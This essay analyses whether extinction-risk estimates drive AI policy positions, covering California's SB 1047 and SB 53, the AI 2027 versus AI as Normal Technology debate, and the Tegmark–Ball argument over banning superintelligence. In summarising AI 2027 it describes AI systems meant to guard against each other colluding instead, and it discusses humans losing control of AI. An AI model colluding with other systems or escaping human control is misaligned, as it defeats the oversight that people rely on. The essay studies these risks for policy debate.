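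Scott Alexander was more direct about motives in his blog Astral Codex Ten, where he described SB 1047 as a bill to reduce the risk of "AI-caused existential catastrophes" and wrote about its backers as his own side. But the coalition was mixed. One co-sponsor, Economic Security Project Action, mainly wanted a public computing cluster for researchers, which the bill also proposed. More than a hundred members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA backed the bill. According to Dean Ball, a policy researcher then at the Mercatus Center and an early critic of the bill, some of them dismissed the possibility of an AI catastrophe altogether.

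The backers' private fears don't weaken the argument from misuse, but they give opponents a reason to worry about later laws, because someone who fears extinction will probably want stricter ones. In the podcast debate, Ball compared regulating models to being "a little bit pregnant", arguing that even a small step would commit the state to a new kind of regulation. Calvin agreed that the bill was a first step, and thought it was a good one. An opponent who expects stricter laws to follow will also weigh the drawbacks of those laws, so extinction risk may affect this opponent's decision even though the bill can be justified without it.

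### Objections that assume the risk is low

Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and investor, told KQED that startups would have to hire lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". He wanted regulation of particular applications, such as deepfake pornography. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it was premature to fear AI as an existential threat, according to VentureBeat.

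Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, objected that the bill concentrated on "hypothetical existential risks" and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination and job losses. In her letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024), she said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Wiener replied that California was considering about 30 other AI bills, several of them on the harms she named, which answers the complaint about priorities fairly well. He also cited national security experts who thought models were close to being useful for building biological weapons. The evidence for this was less settled, since it consisted largely of expert warnings about what models would soon be able to do.

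Bengio and colleagues also replied that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Calvin said similarly on the podcast that a company would not be liable if the severe harms never happened. But the bill would have imposed some costs even if the sceptics were right, because companies would have had to pay for audits and legal advice either way. Ball also described how a company could face a lawsuit even if AI never became very powerful. In his example, hackers use a chatbot during an expensive attack, and an ambitious prosecutor sues the chatbot's developer. The court might have only fragments of what the hackers asked, and one judge's ruling on whether the model "materially enabled" the attack could set the standard for the whole country. Calvin answered that ordinary negligence law already leaves such questions to judges, and Ball replied that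 people rarely win negligence cases against software companies.

### Objections that might survive a high risk

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in Fortune (2024) that the bill would harm universities, small companies and open-source developers. These groups rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Lofgren expected large companies to stop releasing such models if they could be held liable for what others did with them. She also thought nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off.

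The critics seem to have been wrong about the shutdown requirement, at least in the bill's later versions. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who supported the bill, pointed out in a reply to Li that it didn't apply to open models outside the developer's control, and this exemption is in the final text. The concern about liability was stronger. Ball expected Meta to be legally responsible for the vast majority of modified versions of its next open model, because few people spend $10 million on fine-tuning. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, supported the bill but thought the $10 million threshold was too high and possibly unfair to Meta. Calvin stressed that Meta would only have to take reasonable care, not guarantee that nobody misused the model.

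This objection depends more on the risk than it first appears to. If a model could help an amateur start a pandemic, stopping its free release would be one of the bill's main benefits. Lofgren accepted that the danger might justify restrictions on open models but added that "current evidence suggests otherwise." Ball, who described himself as an accelerationist in some sense, thought his own side had no good plan for releasing very powerful AI openly.

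Critics also complained about unclear standards. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called the bill "troublingly vague" and said auditors had no agreed measures of AI safety. Lofgren noted that the official guidance that developers were supposed to follow did not yet exist. Wiener replied that the federal standards agency had published a detailed draft, and that waiting for complete clarity would mean never passing a law. Anthropic thought that rapid progress made regulation urgent but also meant that nobody yet knew the best precautions. It proposed letting each company write its own safety plan and making the company more liable if the plan was poor. Unclear standards would make the bill less effective, but a high enough risk could still justify passing it.

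OpenAI (2024) raised a different objection in its opposition letter. It accepted the aim of making frontier AI safe, but argued that chemical, biological and nuclear threats are national security matters for the federal government. Wiener responded that the company "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He and other supporters also doubted that Congress would act. Anthropic agreed that federal rules might be best in theory, but didn't expect them in time.

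Labenz noticed that OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to expect very powerful AI soon, yet took different sides on the bill. Ball attributed this to a disagreement about which level of government should act. A company also has an interest in leaving regulation to Congress, which may never pass a bill, but nothing in the letter shows whether that was OpenAI's reason. Either way, a higher estimate of the risk would probably not have changed OpenAI's position, because a greater threat to national security would strengthen its argument for federal control.

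Finally, some opponents wanted to regulate the uses of AI instead of the models. Daniel Jeffries, who ran an AI startup, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that autonomous weapons, self-driving cars and voice-cloning scams were better targets. Andreessen Horowitz added that bioweapons and large cyberattacks were already illegal. Scott Alexander replied that if al-Qaeda modified one of Meta's models for terrorism, the state could hardly expect al-Qaeda to follow Californian rules. The law may be able to reach a company or criminal behind a scam, and punishing offenders can deter others, but punishment for a mass-casualty attack comes too late and may not deter the attacker at all. The case for regulating only uses therefore weakens as the plausible harm grows. Of the four objections, only the one that a state is the wrong level of government to regulate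 AI is not weakened at all by a higher estimate of that harm.

### Would a different estimate have changed anyone's position?

Calvin, Ball and Lofgren said enough about their reasons to allow a partial test.

Calvin thought the bill's transparency rules, guidance and whistleblower protections were good under "quite a lot of different possibilities" about how important AI would become. He compared the situation to discovering a virus that may or may not cause a pandemic, when it is sensible to start on a vaccine but too early to shut down society. He said support for an international pause, by contrast, would rest on a very specific view of AI's benefits and drawbacks. So extinction risk does not seem to be a crux for his support of the bill, although he was a lobbyist with a reason to make it appeal to sceptics. He didn't say whether he would still want SB 1047 if the risks of extinction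 and catastrophic misuse were both close to zero.

Labenz asked Ball whether he would accept the bill if he were more confident of powerful AI by 2027. Ball said that the pace of AI progress was "the fundamental question" for him. He wanted much more evidence of dramatic advances within five to ten years before accepting the costs of regulating models. Ball's crux is about capabilities, and someone could expect very powerful AI without expecting it to kill anyone.

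Even so, Ball never said that he would then support California's bill. He doubted that the state agency involved was competent to oversee AI, and feared that other states would resent following California's rules. He did say that a simplified federal version could work for a few years. Faster progress would probably have moved him towards a federal law like SB 1047, while his view of California's bill would probably have depended on whether Congress was willing to act.

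Ball and the bill's supporters also disagreed about how the government would respond to alarming new models. Ball thought such models would push Congress to legislate, as Covid-19 had prompted drastic measures within weeks. Steve Newman, another guest on the podcast, was less confident, because governments had since neglected cheap preparations for the next pandemic. Calvin expected a late response to come from a few national security officials, with little public debate about the costs. Whether waiting is safe depends on these predictions about government, none of which is an estimate of extinction risk.

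Lofgren's letter suggests that better evidence of danger would have removed some of her objections, particularly on open models, though it might not have been enough to win her support. After the veto, in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she said that AI rules should rest on "empirical data" and that the issue belonged at the federal level. She never said what she would want if the danger were clear and Congress still did nothing. She already supported two parts of the bill, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster.

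### Newsom's veto

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not justify the veto by calling the danger remote. He also rejected the view that states had no role, writing that a "California-only approach may well be warranted". He therefore disagreed with both the sceptics about risk and OpenAI.

Governor Gavin Newsom's main complaint was that the bill selected models by their size and cost. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that large models would face strict standards even when people used them for basic tasks. He wanted rules that considered whether a system made critical decisions, handled sensitive data or operated in a high-risk setting, and that were based on analysis of how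 AI capabilities were developing.

Newsom was right that the bill left out small models. From 2027 the state could have changed the threshold for computing power, but a newly trained model would still have had to cost over $100 million to be covered. Scott Alexander nonetheless found Newsom's explanation hard to believe. Opponents had demanded the exemption for small models, and he doubted that anyone had opposed the bill because of it. He suspected that wealthy allies had influenced Newsom, among them the investor Ron Conway, who had helped Newsom survive a recall campaign in 2021 and apparently lobbied against SB 1047. This motive is plausible, but Alexander relied on anonymous sources who had supported the bill, and he had no direct evidence.

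Taken at face value, Newsom's veto message implies that a higher estimate of the risk would have made him want a different bill sooner. It doesn't show whether he would have signed SB 1047 if he had thought the risk was high enough.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

Astral Codex Ten quotes Ball's suggestion, made after the veto, to split SB 1047 into smaller proposals on audits, whistleblowers and transparency. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, kept the parts on transparency and whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

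| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties apply to | Developers of models costing over $100 million to train | Frontier developers with yearly revenue over $500 million |
| Harms | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut a model down | Yes | No |
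| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes |
| Largest penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

New York followed a similar course. In June 2025 its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which would have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing to amendments that removed the ban and brought the act close to SB 53, though with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and the amended RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

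Newsom was the most important person to change sides. Anthropic, which had only said that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", endorsed SB 53 outright, and Ball praised the new bill's restraint. OpenAI changed its position less. In a letter about state regulation, it urged Newsom to align California's rules with federal and global standards, much the same argument it had made against SB 1047.

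The simplest explanation for the wider agreement is that the rules had become less burdensome. Anthropic's behaviour in 2024 supports this. Goldman reported that in June Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the regulation in SB 1047 was coming too early. By 21 August the company thought the bill was probably worthwhile, and gave the amendments as the reason. It had called the risks real and serious in both of its letters that summer, so its position changed because of the amendments rather than a new view of the risks.

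Estimates of the risk may have risen as well. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their newest models would help people make biological weapons. In June 2025 an expert group that Newsom had appointed and Li co-led reported that evidence of such dangers had grown. The new evidence may have made Newsom more willing to sign a bill, and it is the kind that he and Lofgren had said they wanted.

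But if higher risk estimates had been the main cause, some of the 2024 opponents should have become willing to accept the audits, the liability or the ban on dangerous releases. Legislators instead removed those provisions and left mostly transparency requirements, which people with very different forecasts of AI can support. A less burdensome rule also tends to reduce risk less, so the agreement came partly from asking for less protection. Finding out how far risk estimates had moved would have required offering Newsom and the other opponents the 2024 bill again.

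## AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology: opposed forecasts, shared policies

California's legislators had to weaken SB 1047 before people with different forecasts of AI could accept it. In November 2025, two groups of authors with opposed forecasts instead listed the policies they both wanted. One group's paper, *AI 2027*, predicts that AI will transform the world within a decade, while the other's, *AI as Normal Technology*, predicts changes spread over several decades, like those that followed electricity. *AI as Normal Technology* also argues that nobody can estimate extinction risk well enough to base a law on it, which would make the threshold calculation useless.

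### Fast self-improvement or slow diffusion

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. Its authors include Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Scott Alexander, the blogger who supported SB 1047. In the scenario, AI takes over programming at the leading companies and then the rest of AI research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, a process known as recursive self-improvement, and superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027. In the worst branch, American and Chinese systems that were supposed to guard against each other make a deal instead. In a better one, imperfect controls give humanity enough time to cope.

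The authors never presented 2027 as a certainty. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median forecast when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median for AI that can do virtually everything top humans can do was 2028, while Lifland and Larsen's was 2031.

Two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the opposite view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they still expect enormous effects. But they expect these to take time, because researchers have to invent methods, companies have to turn them into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first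 central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. The game-playing program AlphaZero could train against itself in a few hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because they had to learn on real roads, where mistakes are dangerous. On this view, even if an AI improved its own design in a laboratory, its wider effects would still be limited by how quickly people could test it in the real world and adopt it.

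In the AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Alexander and his co-authors argue that the most aggressive users, not cautious institutions, set the pace of adoption. They cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. They also argue that because teenagers learn to drive in a few months, slow learning may be a weakness of present AI that later systems will overcome. And because AI companies can use their own models immediately, they argue, self-improvement could begin before most of the economy has adopted those models.

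Narayanan and Kapoor cited a different statistic about doctors in a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The two surveys count different uses, so they could both be right. But if the groups can't agree on how fast AI is spreading now, they probably won't agree on its future pace.

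The guide also says that Alexander misidentified the crux. He treats recursive self-improvement as one, but the guide says it isn't one for its side, because better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the technology. A footnote admits, though, that the whole AI as Normal Technology thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, which makes it close to a crux for that side too.

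### The case against extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the principle that a state should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. They conclude that anyone who uses a probability to support a restriction has to justify that probability to the people the restriction would burden. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay in their newsletter, they argue that no one can justify a probability of extinction by AI in this way.

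Insurers justify their estimate of a driver's risk with records of similar drivers, called a reference class. Extinction by AI has no useful reference class. Forecasters have tried animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely people are to build superintelligence or lose control of it.

A tested theory can sometimes make up for missing records. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and know how impacts become rarer with size, so they can estimate how often one large enough to threaten humanity will occur. AI has no comparable theory. Some researchers calculate when human-level AI might arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even knowing the correct date would not help predict whether people could control it.

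That leaves personal judgement. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates was at least 100 times the lower quartile of the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor think past accuracy can't show whose estimates of rare events to trust. Suppose forecaster F always gives the true probability of an event, and G does the same but answers 1% whenever the true probability is lower. G would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. But if true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, only 1% of G's answers are wrong, each by less than one percentage point, so G's track record would look almost as good as F's.

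If G's minimum answer is ε, F's average advantage per question is roughly ε² on the logarithmic score and ε³ on the Brier score, two standard ways to grade forecasts. Luck affects each individual score much more than this advantage does, so the number of questions needed to tell F and G apart grows like 1/ε⁴ on the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ on the Brier score. For ε = 0.01, that is about a hundred million questions and a trillion questions, respectively.

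These figures assume that F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, most of the luck would cancel out, and roughly 1,000 questions about events with a true probability below 1% would be enough. That is a lot, but not impossible. The harder problem is that skill at forecasting other rare events may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that published estimates are too high. The logarithmic score penalizes forecasters infinitely for ruling out an event that then happens, but only mildly for exaggerating a tiny risk. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to take up AI safety research or forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor give less attention to reasons the estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions.

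### Replies to the argument

Defenders of forecasting point out that policymakers will rely on some estimate anyway, since even calling a risk "negligible" is a forecast, only a vaguer one. They add that changes in an estimate can be informative even without a good reference class. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the probability that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, about two weeks before the invasion. This example supports extinction estimates less than it seems to, because history contains many invasions and forecasters quickly find out whether they were right about one.

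A reader of AI as Normal Technology raised a more damaging objection. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are likely to increase existential risk, but they can't be confident of that if such risks are too uncertain to estimate. Their argument undermines an estimate of 0.01% as much as one of 10%. They can still say that restricting freedom needs a better justification than inaction does, but that principle only assigns the burden of proof and doesn't make the danger smaller. Someone could accept everything they say about forecasting and still hold the opposite principle, that companies must justify exposing everyone to a new danger.

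Alexander and his co-authors compare the argument with early reactions to Covid-19. In March 2020, the economist Tyler Cowen described a group who doubted that the virus would spread widely, because the world usually changes slowly. The AI Futures Project objects to the assumption that people who are very uncertain should act as if they were sure they were safe. It acknowledges that other scares proved unfounded, such as the one over Halley's Comet in 1910, and asks only that governments make decisions about AI as they make any others under uncertainty.

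Alexander and his co-authors also attack the label "speculative", which Narayanan and Kapoor apply to the risk that AI will cause a catastrophe by pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative if the true danger might be zero and research could reveal this, as further measurements did for an asteroid that at first seemed to have a 2% chance of hitting Earth. They say nuclear war is different because it depends on unpredictable events. Alexander and his co-authors reply that forecasters also disagree about nuclear war, and that the middle half of Metaculus estimates for one before 2050 runs from 16% to 40%. But the top of that range is only 2.5 times the bottom, compared with 48 times for the AI experts in the 2022 tournament, where the middle half of estimates ran from 0.25% to 12%.

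Another reader of the newsletter pointed out that AI risk has no baseline in which people do nothing. People can estimate the danger from an asteroid by assuming that nobody tries to deflect it, but AI exists only if people build it, and companies make their systems controllable partly because customers want that. Better forecasting could not solve this problem. The threshold calculation avoids it as long as p means the risk without one particular rule, and not the risk in a world where nobody works on safety.

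### Resilience and restrictions on access

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help whatever the risk turns out to be. They call this approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage from shocks. "AI as Normal Technology" sorts such policies into four groups.

| Group | Examples | If AI is normal technology | If superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
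| Social foundations | Free press, fair labour markets | Helps | Helps |
| Knowledge and capacity | Risk research, transparency rules, technical experts in government | Helps | Helps |
| Defences | Early warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Wider access and control | Open models, more competition, several regulators | Helps | Could make AI harder to control |

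The first three groups are robust policies. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the fourth as well, though cautiously and with a readiness to change course.

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes what it calls nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licences or bans on open-weight models. It argues that many organisations already know how to train capable models, and that governments would need more and more surveillance to stop them as costs fall. If restrictions left most products relying on a few models, one flaw could affect all of them, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Hospitals and software companies would lose tools for finding their own weaknesses, while determined attackers could still train their own models. Society would also be badly prepared when a restricted model eventually leaked.

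In the threshold formula, this amounts to claiming that r is negative, meaning that restrictions increase the danger. But "AI as Normal Technology" also accepts that nonproliferation might help to contain a superintelligence. If so, r is positive for that danger and negative for others, and the right policy depends on which danger is larger. Narayanan and Kapoor have argued that nobody can estimate which one is.

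The AI Futures Project doubts that ordinary defences would work against a superintelligence. Good passwords and spam filters stop most criminals but not a determined intelligence service. Giving defenders powerful AI would not help if that AI were itself hostile, a problem similar to the one spy agencies face with disloyal agents. The project also denies wanting to ban open models while leaving large companies alone. It expects the companies to build dangerous systems first, and says that most real proposals would restrict those companies or rely on treaties between countries. Such rules would still face the objection about enforcement, though not the one about concentrating power.

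In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor clarified which policies they oppose in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that a policy needs a stronger justification if it targets harms that have not yet appeared, burdens people who are not responsible for them, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They reject licensing and limits on open-weight models, but object less to voluntary tests before release, which could give defenders time to prepare. They also call export controls on chips "a modest intervention", although their 2025 essay listed them among the policies to reject.

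They expect nonproliferation to gain a few months at most, because freely available models soon catch up with the best ones. A few months may make little difference if AI progresses at its past pace, but a great deal could happen in that time if AI is rapidly improving itself. So the value of a delay also depends on how fast AI will progress, which the two groups forecast differently.

People with a more alarming view of AI don't always support restrictions. *AI is Not Normal Technology* calls Narayanan and Kapoor's view "deeply wrong" but suspects their policies are right, because slowing down would weaken defences while adversaries kept improving their attacks.

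### What the joint statement covers

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, hosted a two-day workshop. Larsen, Kapoor and the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini tried to find near-term questions on which they strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they failed. Carlini then wrote the first draft of what became Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan as further authors. They agree on these policies:

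- Nobody should let current AI make important decisions or control critical systems, such as nuclear weapons and data centres.
- Developers of frontier models should have to disclose their safety measures, and should publish detailed reports on why they believe their systems are safe.
- Independent auditors should evaluate these systems during and after training.
- Whistleblowers should have stronger protection, and independent safety researchers should have legal safe harbours.
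- Governments should build up the technical expertise to follow and evaluate AI.
- Governments should look out for companies that use AI to speed up AI research in secret.

Both groups also support alignment research and agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. They describe many of their proposals as sensible "in any possible future world". In effect, each group says it would still want these policies if the other's forecast were right. This is better evidence than the surveys offer, because the authors considered the other forecast and said what they would do. The statement contains no probability of extinction, but the exact probability is unlikely to affect whether to adopt a policy that makes sense in both futures.

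Some of the agreement may be temporary. *AI 2027* suggests that it might make sense to hand important decisions to AI once developers have rigorously shown that it is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to remain in control and want institutions to keep them there. If AI became much better than people at running power grids or government departments, keeping it out would mean accepting much worse performance, and the two sides might no longer want the same rule.

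The shared list also goes further than California's SB 53 because it includes independent audits, which legislators had left out. In their May 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor saw no concrete federal action on transparency, audits or safe harbours for researchers, despite the agreement. They blame the number of people in the federal government who can block a decision. Resilience needs many agencies to cooperate, whereas a president acting alone can impose some restrictions on companies. Expert agreement on low-burden rules is not enough to get them passed.

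The Asterisk statement doesn't mention pauses, licensing, bans on superintelligence or limits on open models, and it doesn't explain why. Its authors wrote it to record what they agreed on, so the omissions don't show how far apart they are on these policies or whether they tried to find a compromise.

### The shared forecasts a year later

The statement also contains forecasts for the rest of the decade. Strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means AI that can do almost everything top humans can do, including learning and working on its own.

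| Shared forecast, November 2025 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI might beat experts on all the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | Open, and hard to prove wrong because it says only "might" |
| AI might still be unreliable at simple tasks, such as booking a flight, at the end of 2029 | Open |
| People will still do most jobs in early 2029 | Holding so far |
| Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029 | Some of the *AI 2027* authors seem to have abandoned it |
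| AI will not be able to discover new science independently by early 2029 | Looks wrong for mathematics |

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #196*, describes it as one of a rapid series of AI proofs. Because Alpöge contributed, the proof was not fully independent. But the forecast was supposed to hold for another two years, and whether it still does now depends on how strictly one reads "independent".

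AI has done worse at research whose results are harder to check. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected AI research papers written by leading systems. Kapoor and his coauthors see a growing gap between such open-ended work and tasks with easily verified answers. The Riemann result fits this pattern because a computer can check a mathematical proof line by line, but the result still contradicts the forecast if mathematics counts as science.

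The forecasters behind *AI 2027* have since moved their timelines later, then earlier. By November 2025, the median dates for strong AGI had slipped to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

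A much larger change came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. A company would rather rely on such an AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of reaching this point before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028, which is hard to reconcile with the shared forecast about strong AGI.

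Their main evidence is an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. From these figures, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's speed-up of research is five months ahead of the scenario. But METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, also found that quantitative measures of AI had advanced at only about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. The November forecast therefore relies heavily on an uncertain estimate for one company.

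Narayanan and Kapoor have changed their views less. In September 2025 they thought the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. In a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argued that their framework is correct "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through recursive self-improvement. Narayanan took that possibility seriously but was "not particularly losing sleep over it." On the day the new *AI 2027* forecasts came out, Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation that will regularly test how close AI is to automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor still expect slow human and organisational change to limit AI's effects, and still want resilience to be central to policy.

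The two groups have therefore moved further apart on timing since they signed the statement. Neither has withdrawn its support for the shared policies, and Narayanan and Kapoor repeated theirs in May 2026. If that support had depended on a particular forecast, the events of 2026 should have strained the agreement somewhat.

### The rules that depend on the forecast

The earlier essays suggest how each group would view more burdensome rules if it changed its forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor write that nonproliferation would be appealing, and perhaps necessary, if future AI were a superintelligence. Alexander and his co-authors accept that ordinary methods of control might work indefinitely if AI stayed as limited as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Whether and when AI will become superintelligent is therefore close to a double crux for restrictions on access.

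Like Dean Ball's crux about SB 1047, this crux concerns capabilities, not extinction risk itself. A new forecast might not settle the disagreement, because Narayanan and Kapoor would still doubt that governments could enforce the restrictions and might still object to limiting freedom on contested grounds. Neither group has said whether it would support a specific pause or licensing law if the other's forecast were right.

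The AI Futures Project says it would still take "basic common-sense steps" now if the danger were 25 to 200 years away. It compares the situation with climate change and antibiotic resistance, which earlier generations could have addressed more easily. Near-term danger is therefore not a crux for its support of preparation that imposes little burden. It doesn't say whether it would accept a burdensome restriction today to prevent a danger a century away.

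The *AI 2027* authors regard Narayanan and Kapoor as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The two sides still disagree about policies that reduce one danger while increasing another or slowing the economy. In these cases, Narayanan and Kapoor would usually accept somewhat more existential risk than the *AI 2027* authors would. Judging such policies is hard without at least a rough estimate of the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor can argue for audits without saying how likely a catastrophe is, but when they recommend spreading open models, which might make a superintelligence harder to control, they are assuming that this danger is small enough to accept.

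## The Tegmark–Ball debate on banning superintelligence

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangers from powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and when the public strongly supports building it. Asterisk's joint statement, which came out a month later, doesn't mention such a ban.

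Neither condition includes a probability of extinction. Scientists would have to agree that superintelligence was safe, but the Statement doesn't define how low the risk must be. Public support is required regardless of safety, so even if scientists proved that superintelligence could never kill anyone, the prohibition would continue until the public wanted the technology. Someone who accepts both conditions could therefore support the ban even if the extinction risk were zero.

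More than 71,000 people have signed. The signatories include Prince Harry, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the institute, says their reasons varied. Mike Mullen, a former head of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Others feared that workers would end up on handouts, and some religious leaders thought superintelligence would harm human dignity. A lower estimate of extinction risk would give these people little reason to withdraw their signatures.

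Tegmark also says that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figure probably comes from the institute's own polling. The blogger thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that 64% agreed with the Statement, a clear majority, while 5% supported the status quo. However, the remaining 31% did neither.

### Approval before release

In Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a late 2025 episode of the podcast Doom Debates, Tegmark defended the Statement against Ball. Since criticising SB 1047, Ball had worked in the White House, where he was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

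Ball first objected that nobody could define superintelligence well enough to ban it. Tegmark replied that a law wouldn't need a definition, only a list of the harms legislators wanted to prevent, such as helping terrorists build biological weapons or overthrowing the US government. He wanted AI companies to face something like the approval process for new drugs. Before releasing a powerful system, a company would have to give independent experts a quantitative case that its benefits outweighed its harms. For the most powerful systems, the company would also have to show that it could keep them under control.

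Tegmark's main example was thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe birth defects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) makes companies run trials and report whatever side effects they find, and has no special rule against drugs that cause babies to be born without limbs. Tegmark said thalidomide had harmed more than 100,000 American babies, but it harmed roughly 10,000 worldwide. Very few were in the United States because the FDA hadn't approved the drug, which supports his argument better than his own figure does.

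Ball doubted that the approach would carry over to AI. Aviation regulators check specific claims about a plane's parts, such as the chemistry of the turbine blades, rather than asking the manufacturer to prove that the plane will never crash. Ball didn't see what the equivalent claims would be for a system that people can use for almost anything. He preferred to let companies release products, let courts deal with any harm, and turn the lessons into standards over a decade or more. In the meantime, governments could guard physical bottlenecks, for instance by requiring DNA synthesis companies to check whether an order could produce a pathogen.

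Tegmark answered that learning from accidents worked for cars and fire but fails when even one accident is too many, which is why nobody can buy a hydrogen bomb. He asked whom a company would compensate if everyone were dead. Ball conceded that if a model helped cause $100 trillion of damage, a lawsuit would bankrupt the developer and leave most of the damage uncompensated, so he accepted that extreme risks can justify rules beyond liability. But he didn't think anyone had given persuasive evidence of how AI would cause extinction.

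### Two estimates of different events

About an hour into the debate, the moderator, Liron Shapira, suggested that the real crux might be p(doom) and asked both men for theirs. Ball said about 0.01%, and Tegmark said over 90%. The two men were estimating different things, so the roughly 9,000-fold difference can't be taken at face value.

| | Ball | Tegmark |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | About 0.01% | Over 90% |
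| Event | AI takes over the world and kills large numbers of people | Humans lose control |
| Assumed policy | No additional regulation | Nothing like an FDA for AI |
| Assumes that someone builds superintelligence | No | Apparently yes |
| Period | Not stated | Not stated |

Tegmark later stressed that his figure assumed no regulation and that he was "actually quite optimistic", partly because he expects China to forbid systems it can't control. His overall estimate must therefore be lower. For example, it might be about 18% if he thought governments had an 80% chance of preventing an uncontrolled release.

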